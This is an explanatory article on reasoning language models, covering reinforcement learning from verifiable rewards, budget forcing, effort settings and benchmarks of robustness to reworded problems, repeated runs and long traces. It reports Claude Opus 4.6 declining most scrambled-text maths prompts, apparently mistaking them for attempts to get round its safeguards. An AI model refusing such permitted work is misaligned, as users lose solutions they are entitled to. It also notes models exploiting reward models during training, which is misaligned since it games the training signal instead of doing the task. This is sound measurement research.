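# Long reasoning traces, self-verification and the robustness of reasoning language models

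## Reasoning models, test-time scaling and the meanings of robustness

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its training recipe, and by 2026 reasoning was a standard part of new model releases. Writing more before answering usually raises accuracy on hard problems, but it may not make answers robust. A model that solves a problem once may get it wrong when the problem is reworded, the model is run again, its reasoning contains a mistake, or it reasons for longer. Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small models with downloadable weights, because researchers can read and edit their reasoning, while developers of the leading commercial models mostly hide it.

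### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far. Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. An ordinary chat model starts its reply straight away. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), then a special end-of-thinking marker, then the final answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as $T, A = M(x, C)$, where the model $M$ produces a trace $T$ and an answer $A$ from a prompt $x$ and context $C$. Most reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training, and Wang, Yu and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure.

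For example, a model might be asked how many pens Mara has left if she buys 7 boxes of 12 and gives away 15 pens. In its trace, the model might calculate that 7 boxes hold 84 pens, subtract 15 to get 69, and add 15 to 69 as a check. It then writes the marker and the answer, 69. Because the answer comes last, the model computes it from text that already contains the 84, the 69 and the check. If the trace had contained a mistake, the model would have computed the answer from that too.

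Real traces run much longer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills for these tokens but offers only a summary of them. DeepSeek-R1's traces are public, and in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that they follow a regular pattern. The model restates the goal, breaks the problem down until it has an interim answer, and then goes over the solution again, often several times, either re-checking it or setting the problem up differently. Among later open models, Qwen3 worked much like DeepSeek-R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss worked very differently.

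"Reasoning" is a technical term here, and the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) warns against taking it literally in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over what the traces amount to scientifically.

### What the training rewards

The best-documented way to make a reasoning model is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems with known answers, an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models used a reward model, a second neural network trained to score responses. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple verification function $v(x, y)$ and trained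 the language model to maximize the average of $v(x, y)$ minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied the idea to an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate beforehand. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm scored each attempt against its siblings:

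$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts at the pens problem reach the correct answer, 69, and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

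Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether the step is right or wrong. An attempt that computed 7 × 12 as 82 and then reached the correct answer, 69, through a second error would receive the same +1.73 as one with no errors, while an attempt with correct working and a miscopied answer would receive −0.58. A process reward model would instead score each step, but DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because the models being trained learned to exploit the reward models' flaws during large-scale training.

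R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Its responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek-AI called one such passage, in which the model breaks off a derivation and starts again, an "aha moment". Self-verification is this kind of checking, in which a model reviews its own steps or answer without an outside checker.

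Training reinforced self-verification because it led to more correct answers on the training questions. The reward did not require that the checks be sound, or that the model still answer correctly when a question was reworded. It is hard to say how far this applies to the leading models of 2026, since the companies behind most of them have not published their training methods.

### Longer traces, more traces and budget forcing

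Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, rather than when it is trained, to get better answers. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into sequential and parallel scaling. Sequential scaling makes one trace longer, so later steps can use earlier ones. Parallel scaling samples several separate traces and chooses among their answers, for instance by majority vote.

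They introduced budget forcing to shorten or lengthen a single trace. To shorten it, software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the model must immediately give a forced answer based on whatever it has written so far. To lengthen it, software blocks the marker when the model produces it and adds a word such as "Wait", and the model continues from there. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After software blocks the marker and adds "Wait", the model goes through the word again and gets 3.

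Their own model, s1-32B, was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, trained further on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model. Their grader judged only 53.6% of those traces correct, but they kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process. Budget forcing raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, a figure that later papers often repeat. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. The gains on two larger tests were also small, from 92.6% to 93.0% on 500 competition mathematics problems and from 56.6% to 59.6% on 198 graduate-level science questions. AIME scores stopped improving by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

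Researchers have since used budget forcing mostly to vary the length of a trace while keeping the model and the problem fixed. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions. One adds "Wait" a set number of times, whatever the resulting length, and the other keeps adding it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens. The word itself matters somewhat. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained for the purpose, which raised accuracy further where "Wait" already helped but brought no significant gain where "Wait" did not.

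### Effort settings

Users of commercial models in 2026 control reasoning through an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. GPT-6 Astra has the same five, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and some smaller GPT-6 models also accept "none". Google offers a similar "thinking level" for its Gemini models.

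These settings work differently from budget forcing. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes its levels as relative guidelines. Within a level, the model writes less on easy problems, and at low effort Claude models skip the trace altogether on simple tasks, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Effort also affects tool calls and the visible reply. Comparing low and max effort therefore means comparing two modes of behavior, and it can't show what would have happened if a particular trace had stopped earlier or continued.

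More reasoning tends to help on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels in September 2026. From low to max effort, output rose about elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score on the company's index, which combines several benchmarks, rose eight points, from 58 to 66. The last step, from xhigh to max, added only one point. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that most of the gain comes by high effort and that gains above that level are uneven.

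Performance also doesn't always rise steadily with reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, but a run labeled "none" scored 35.2%, twice the low-effort score. In a different setup, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so keeping earlier reasoning helped far more here than raising the effort.

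### Why long traces might bring robustness

Three mechanisms give reason to expect reasoning traces to do more than raise average scores. One is serial computation. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many dependent steps within a single token. A trace lets the model write down an intermediate result, such as 84, and start the next step from there. Muennighoff and colleagues expected sequential scaling to beat parallel scaling for this reason.

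A long trace also gives a model room to try another approach. An ordinary chat model typically follows one approach to the end, and if that approach fails, the answer is wrong. Marjanović and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek-R1, which can abandon an approach and try a second. A long trace also gives the model a chance to catch errors, as in the raspberry example. This often takes little computation, since checking 69, for instance, requires only one addition.

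Wang and colleagues call it intuitively reasonable to expect long reasoning and self-verification to make models more robust, but the work they survey, published up to June 2025, often contradicts this. The expectation is that a model with room to work could turn an unusually worded problem into the same sum as the usual wording, and that a random slip in one run would matter less because a check would find it.

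A weakness of this argument is that the model checks its own work. If it misread the pens problem at the start, adding 15 back to 69 confirms the subtraction but does not correct the misreading. Each further step is also another chance to make a mistake. The argument therefore holds only if extra reasoning fixes more errors than it introduces, which has to be tested and may vary by model and problem. Marjanović and colleagues found, for instance, that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell once traces passed a certain length. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance drops as a resource grows.

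### Four properties that can come apart

"Robust" can mean at least four things for a reasoning model, and each needs its own test.

Input robustness means giving the same correct answer when a problem's presentation changes but its solution does not. Suppose the pens problem is reworded to begin with the gift: Mara gave a friend 15 pens out of the 7 boxes she had just bought, each holding a dozen. The answer is still 69. A model that gets the original version right and the reworded one wrong lacks input robustness.

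A model has repeat consistency on a question if it answers correctly on every one of several runs. Two runs can produce different traces and different answers because the software picks tokens with some randomness. Consistency is a much harder standard than a good average. If each run has an independent 90% chance of ending in 69, the chance that all eight of eight runs do so is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

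Trace robustness concerns disturbances in the reasoning itself. For example, a researcher stops the trace after its first step, changes 84 to 82, and lets the model continue. If the model uses the altered number, it will subtract 15 and answer 67. A model with trace robustness still reaches 69, because it recomputes the product or a later check exposes the error.

The last property is keeping a correct answer as the trace grows, when nobody has altered the problem or the text. The trace reaches 69, and an answer forced at that point would be right. It then introduces the possibility that the 15 pens came from an older supply, and ends with 84. Reaching a correct answer during a trace but ending with a wrong one is called harmful overthinking. Average accuracy can hide it. If longer traces fix 12 wrong answers in a set of 100 problems and spoil 4 right ones, accuracy rises by eight points,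 and the four lost answers are visible only inside the traces.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it might answer 69 on a hundred runs of the original wording and fail every time on the reworded one. The last two properties can also conflict. A model that never revisits a step will keep 69 once it reaches it, but will also carry an inserted 82 through to 67. One that readily revises what it has written is more likely to correct the 82, but also more likely to abandon the 69.

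## Reworded problems and repeated runs

A test of input robustness needs each problem in two versions, an original and an altered one. Researchers run a model on both and compare its accuracy. The simplest measure is the drop in percentage points. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, use a relative measure instead, the performance drop rate (PDR):

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the altered problems}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

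If a strong model falls from 90% to 81% and a weak one from 10% to 1%, both lose nine points, but the strong model's PDR is 10% and the weak model's is 90%. The drop in points measures how many more answers will be wrong. The PDR measures the share of its original score that a model lost, and it swings widely for weak models because their original scores are low. Both are net figures, so a model that fails ten questions it used to answer correctly but solves eight it used to fail shows a drop of only two questions.

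### Ordinary rewording

Everyday changes in wording have small effects on capable models, at least on easy problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model write variants of 100 grade-school word problems at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected variants that changed the numbers or the meaning. Three groups of variants changed only how a problem was written, through paraphrase, typing errors or new formatting.

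OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 98% of the original problems correctly. It scored between 96.5% and 98.9% on the three groups, using a measure that gives heavily altered problems more weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed within three points of its baseline. Smaller models did worse, and phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 47% on problems with typing errors. Golsefid defines a collapse point as the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. Of the four models tested, only phi4-mini reached it on these three groups, and only for typing errors.

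*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-AnswerBench, a benchmark built from 400 mathematical olympiad problems. Experts and language models altered the problems by paraphrasing them, renaming objects, changing numbers, adding irrelevant statements or restating the mathematics in another form. One original problem asks for the largest possible value of x + y + z given an equation. In the altered version, the unknowns are the sides of a triangle and the equation looks quite different, but a substitution converts one into the other.

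| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 | 4.9% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 | 4.9% |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 | 7.3% |

All five models did worse on the altered problems, but none lost more than 3.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the fewest points but the largest share of its original score, because it had solved only a quarter of the originals. Averaging over eight runs removes much of the randomness from these scores. Even so, some scores in individual subjects went up. Grok 4, for example, did 2.6 points better on the altered number theory problems than on the originals. With 100 problems per subject, a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much. Some alterations also changed the numbers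 or the question, so the benchmark partly measures how models do on closely related new problems.

### Text that a model must decode first

Scrambling the text does far more damage, at least to some models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Word substitutions | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; swapping terms for their opposites, with definitions; wrapping terms in meaningless labels, with definitions |
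| Interleaving | Mixing the problem with another one line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reordering | Reversing the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word |
| Grids | Writing the text in a zigzag across several rows, around the edge of a rectangle, back and forth along rows, or up and down along columns |

For example, reversing the characters in each word turns "Mara buys 7 boxes" into "araM syub 7 sexob". The numbers, logic and correct answer stay the same, and a short program can restore the original exactly. Except for "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt describes the transformation in plain English and includes an instruction to restore the problem before solving it.

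Across the 13 transformations, GPT-5.4's score fell by about 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 8%. Average drops for the five open-weight models were as high as 54%. These percentages seem to be relative to each model's original score, because drops on some transformations reached 100%, and a drop of 100 percentage points would require a perfect score on the original problems.

All the models handled word substitutions fairly well, but the open-weight models did badly on reordered text and grids. Two of them, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 0% on character-by-character interleaving and on the zigzag. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. A common word is often a single token, and scattering its letters leaves a string of one-character tokens that the model has to reassemble. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's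 score fell from 99% to 65% when the same text ran along columns instead of rows, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 16% to about 1%.

The results don't quite establish Golikov and colleagues' conclusion that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. A model has to restore the text before solving the problem, and it can fail at either step. A model that can't restore a question might solve it easily in its normal form. Scoring the restored text separately would show how much of each drop in accuracy comes from failures to restore it. Golikov and colleagues instead ran a further test that required no restoration, in which models received several unaltered problems in sequence.

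Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, close to the worst open-weight result, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues reviewed its responses and found that it declined most prompts that involved manipulating characters. They hypothesize that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which is reasonable because the user gets no solution, but a refusal doesn't show whether Claude could have decoded and solved the problem. Its 52% drop therefore can't be compared with Qwen3-30B's 47% to judge how well the two models reason about scrambled text.

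### Answers cut off by a token limit

A limit on output length can also lower accuracy. Golikov and colleagues stopped every response at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Unscrambling a problem uses some of those tokens, which leaves fewer for solving it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running and evaluating these models, reports that raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another experiment, with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and harmed one, because responses had almost always finished within the lower limit. Harder tasks can exhaust much larger limits. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models on a guessing game, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and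 reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing the visible answer. After the experimenters switched it to medium effort, it beat two other models running at high effort.

The 32,000-token limit probably explains part of the drop on scrambled text. On the rectangle task, Nvidia's Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved nothing, so many of its runs must have hit the limit or come close. But on the column-wise grid, Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens and still got only about 1% right. At that average, at most 41% of its runs could have reached the limit, so more than half finished under it with a wrong answer.

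### Rewrites that make the problem harder

*RIDE* changes the problem itself. Li and colleagues wanted rewrites that language models would find harder, and they began by measuring difficulty. They had 35 models answer 2,000 hard questions and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assigns each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$, and the chance of a correct answer is

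$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If a rewrite raises the difficulty by 1, the chance falls to about 27%. Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which of two questions is harder. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions, using the network's predictions as one reward and a correctness check as another. The trained model rewrote 30 AIME problems and 40 from the AMC, an easier American competition. GPT-5 and human annotators checked the results.

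The mean PDR was 21.73%, but older and smaller models contributed most of it. Llama 4 Scout went from nine correct AIME answers to one, a PDR of 88.9%. GPT-5 went from 28 to 26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 27. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and rerunning the original test could easily change a score by two questions.

A more basic problem is that doing worse on a harder question isn't a failure of input robustness. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original problem is to find how many times someone must draw ten marbles from a bag of 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. The rewrite raises the chance to 99% and specifies an approximation method, and the answer changes from 76 to 93.

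Li and colleagues argue that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Among rewrites that changed only wording, numbers or irrelevant details, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by a margin far larger than chance would explain (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). This is some evidence of fragility, but they assumed that these rewrites were no harder for people, and new numbers can easily make a calculation harder. They also trained the rewriting model by rewarding it for questions that language models tend to get wrong, so a one-sided result isn't surprising.

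*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which entrants use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still answer a problem correctly after the problem is changed. The organizers turn olympiad problems into templates, each with blanks for the numbers and a short program that computes the correct answer for whatever values fill them. They can then generate as many variants as they like, and can also rephrase a problem, rename its variables, move it to a different setting or add typos.

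Some of the listed drops are large. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after rephrasing, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added, and Qwen3.5 fell from 60% to 20% on a third when only the names changed. But these are selected examples on single problems, so they don't show how common such drops are. The scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per version. If so, a model with a true accuracy of 45% on both versions would get at least three more answers right on one version than on the other about one time in four. Anyone who tries many problems and many kinds of change will find some gaps of that size by luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for the larger drops.

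### Memorized originals

Many competition problems are on the internet with their answers, so they may be in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems by reasoning and has memorized the answers to another 20. It scores 80% on the originals. If altering the problems makes the memorized answers useless, the score falls to 60% even though the model has no trouble with the new wording, because the original score overstated how many problems it could solve.

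Memorization explains the drops on some tests better than on others. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorized answer wrong, and Luong and colleagues altered their olympiad problems specifically to prevent recall. If the changes worked, recall was adding only a few points to the five models' original scores. Memorization is a weaker explanation for the scrambled AIME problems, because a model that decodes one recovers the original text and can still use whatever it memorized. The AIMO organizers can test the explanation more directly, because half of their problems have never appeared online and they plan to report results for published and unpublished problems separately. The drops should be smaller on the unpublished problems if memorization causes them.

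None of these tests covers the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. GPT-5.4 lost only about 3% on scrambled text, so the average drop for its successors is probably small too, though they could still do much worse on particular problems.

### Right on every run

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they answer the same question. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each run, while model B always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest. Both average 90%. Over eight runs, A gets all eight right on only 43% of the questions, and B does so on 90%. If one correct answer in eight runs is enough, A does better, because it succeeds on practically every question while B still fails the same 10%.

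In general, if $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer on question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, the two scores over $k$ independent runs are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass^k requires a model to solve a problem on all k runs, while pass@k requires at least one success. A model that averages 90% could score anywhere from 43% to 90% on pass^8. It would score 43% if it had a 90% chance of solving every problem on each independent run, and 90% if it always solved the same 90% of problems and never solved the rest.

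Randomness between runs also affects tests of input robustness. If model A answers each question once in its original form and once in a reworded form that doesn't affect its accuracy, it will get the original right and the reworded version wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the questions, and do the opposite on another 9%. Counting only the first group would show a weakness that doesn't exist. Štefánik and colleagues plan to guard against this by leaving out problems that a model doesn't reliably solve in their original form.

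The amount of reasoning also varies between runs. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that repeated calls with the same query varied substantially in cost, and hidden reasoning tokens are one source of this variation. If a trace usually ends close to the token limit, variation in its length can determine whether the model finishes its answer. In its own experiment, the paper makes five calls on each of 30 AIME 2026 problems and doesn't count the extra calls as extra problems. The repeated calls measure how consistently a model handles those problems, but 30 problems is still a small sample.

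### Easy questions and the 2026 frontier

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how consistently the leading models of late 2026 answer questions that most people find easy. It tests 18 models on 544 short tasks, some in text and some with images. One task asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four, each with a starting question and three close variants.

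The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four chances at a family, they always succeeded at least once. But when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. So the best models can do nearly all of these tasks but don't do them every time. The family score combines repeat consistency with input robustness, so it doesn't show on its own which of the two a model lacks.

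These numbers overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model. The questions therefore cover known weak spots, although the newest models tested were not among the five used to select them.

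Most of the remaining errors also have little to do with reasoning. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. One likely reason is that the extra reasoning starts from the same misread picture.

More computation can also make models more resistant to adversarial inputs, which are written to make them misbehave. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found this with 12 open-weight models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, but the effect can reverse when the reasoning trace is exposed.

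## Accuracy as the reasoning trace grows

Researchers often plot a model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning traces, and many of these curves fall at the long end. To judge whether the model's answers got worse because it reasoned for too long, a reader needs to know what determined the length of each trace and which traces the researchers counted at each length.

| What the researchers do | Traces counted at each length | What a fall can mean |
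|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop by itself, then sort its traces by length | Only traces that ended near that length | Hard problems and bad runs take longer, or long reasoning does harm |
| Raise the token limit and mark unfinished answers wrong | One or more for every problem | Chance variation |
| Force answers from running traces at a series of lengths | Only traces still running | Successful traces have finished and left the count, or answers got worse |
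| Block the end of the trace and add "Wait" | One or more for every problem | Answers got worse |

Raising the token limit can't lower accuracy except by chance, because a trace that finishes within 8,000 tokens would run the same way under a limit of 16,000.

### Traces that end on their own

When a model ends its own reasoning traces, the longer ones are usually less accurate. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems. It answered correctly in 71.9% of traces shorter than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those longer than 12,000. They interpret this as evidence of overthinking, but also report that the long traces tended to come from harder problems. A model that fails on a hard problem after 12,000 tokens would probably also have failed if it had stopped at 4,000.

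Accuracy falls much more steeply with length for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its peak. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* interprets an unusually long DeepSeek-R1 trace as a sign that the model is struggling. Another possible reason for the difference is that Qwen3-30B-Thinking solves more of the hard problems.

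Comparing traces on the same problem keeps difficulty constant. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from the full-size DeepSeek-R1 for each of 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's traces by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, and the average over all 30 followed the same pattern. In multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than 12, whatever the length of the trace. Accuracy rose and then fell with length only for numbers of seven to 11 digits.

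*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that trace length matters mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct trace, or slightly shorter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which covers ten models, finds that among traces for the same question, shorter ones are more often correct.

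So difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but these comparisons don't show that length causes mistakes. Suppose that in one run on the pens problem, the model misreads a box of 12 as a box of 10 and gets 55. It rereads the question, can't reconcile its numbers, and rechecks them several times before settling on 55. The misreading made the trace both long and wrong, and stopping early would also have produced 55. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of their result. The other is that the model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Trace length alone can't distinguish between the two, and the researchers warn against treating the result as evidence against test-time scaling.

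### Raising the limit

Accuracy can rise sharply when researchers raise the token limit and let the model stop by itself. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on 60 AIME problems. It scored 9.2% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 34.2% with 16,000, 65.4% with 32,000 and 78.8% with 64,000. Much of this gain came from traces that could finish only under the higher limits. At the 8,000-token limit, 95% of responses ran out of tokens, compared with about 7% at 64,000, and an unfinished response counted as wrong. The scores therefore don't show whether the extra tokens improved answers that the model could already have given.

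In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested this more directly on Qwen3.5-9B by forcing an answer whenever a trace reached the token limit. On a set of 1,276 hard problems, 213 traces were still running at 32,000 tokens. Lorup recorded their forced answers, then let the same traces continue to a limit of 80,000 tokens. Continuing produced a net gain of 32 correct answers (95% interval 20 to 45).

### Forcing finished traces to continue

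Ghosal and colleagues, in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, added "Wait" to make models continue reasoning when they would otherwise have stopped. They tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Without the added "Wait", the 1.5B model had 82.2% accuracy on GSM8K and wrote an average of 385 tokens. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, but as they kept adding it, accuracy fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

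Every point on this curve includes all the problems, so the fall means that the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones. In one example, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly gave the profit as $70,000, and gave the same answer when forced to reason for about 5,000 tokens. At about 12,000 tokens, it gave a loss of $10,000.

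The GSM8K result is an extreme case, since the longest traces were about 41 times their natural length. On MATH-500, the same model scored 83.2% at its natural average of 2,657 tokens, gained 1.5 points by 4,983 tokens, and fell to 78.3% by 16,109, about six times the natural length. Accuracy also eventually declined for the other two models, and when Ghosal and colleagues fixed an exact or a minimum number of tokens.

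Larger models seem to lose less, at least up to 16,000 tokens. Zhou, Ling and colleagues used budget forcing to set traces to a series of fixed lengths. On 60 AIME problems, their 32B relative of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1-32B fell from 47.6% to 45.8% between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. One problem is 1.7 points, so each of these declines amounts to about one problem or less. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek-R1 relative fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions. In both tests, the decline was far smaller than the gain before it.

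Adding "Wait" a few times to a reasoning trace can also be harmless. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B under a 4,000-token limit. The trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on AIME problems even when allowed 64,000. Under the 64,000-token limit, adding "Wait" up to four times left its AIME accuracy unchanged and raised its scores by 2.7 points on science questions and 5.0 points on coding. The insertions added fewer than 3,000 tokens on average, so this experiment doesn't show what happens at many times the natural length.

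### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues argue that "Wait" produces even the early gain in accuracy by making the model's answers more varied, not by improving its reasoning. Some variety helps when the model's usual answer is wrong, because more of its answers are then right. Too much variety spreads the answers so widely that fewer of them are right.

They illustrate this with a model in one dimension. Answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The reward is another bell curve, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, which is highest at the ideal answer and falls off on both sides. If $d$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, the expected reward is

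$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_a^2)}} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_a^2)}\right)$$

As $\sigma_a^2$ grows, the exponential term rises because more answers reach the region that earns a reward, while the fraction in front shrinks because the answers are spread more thinly. The two effects balance when $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_a^2 = d^2$. With a distance of 2 and a reward variance of 1, the best answer variance is 4 − 1 = 3.

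| Answer variance | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 0.088 |

The reward more than doubles and then declines, although the center of the answers never moves closer to the target. If the center starts within $\sigma_r$ of the target ($d \le \sigma_r$), any added variance lowers the reward.

To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when a model's output is less predictable. For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell. Because entropy rose in both phases, the increase alone can't explain why accuracy began to fall.

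Some of the measured entropy probably comes from differences in wording. Even if accuracy had already fallen to 70% by 6,136 tokens, an entropy of 2.79 (using natural logarithms) would require the wrong answers to include more than 1,000 different numbers. A small model that gets a grade-school problem wrong is unlikely to produce that many.

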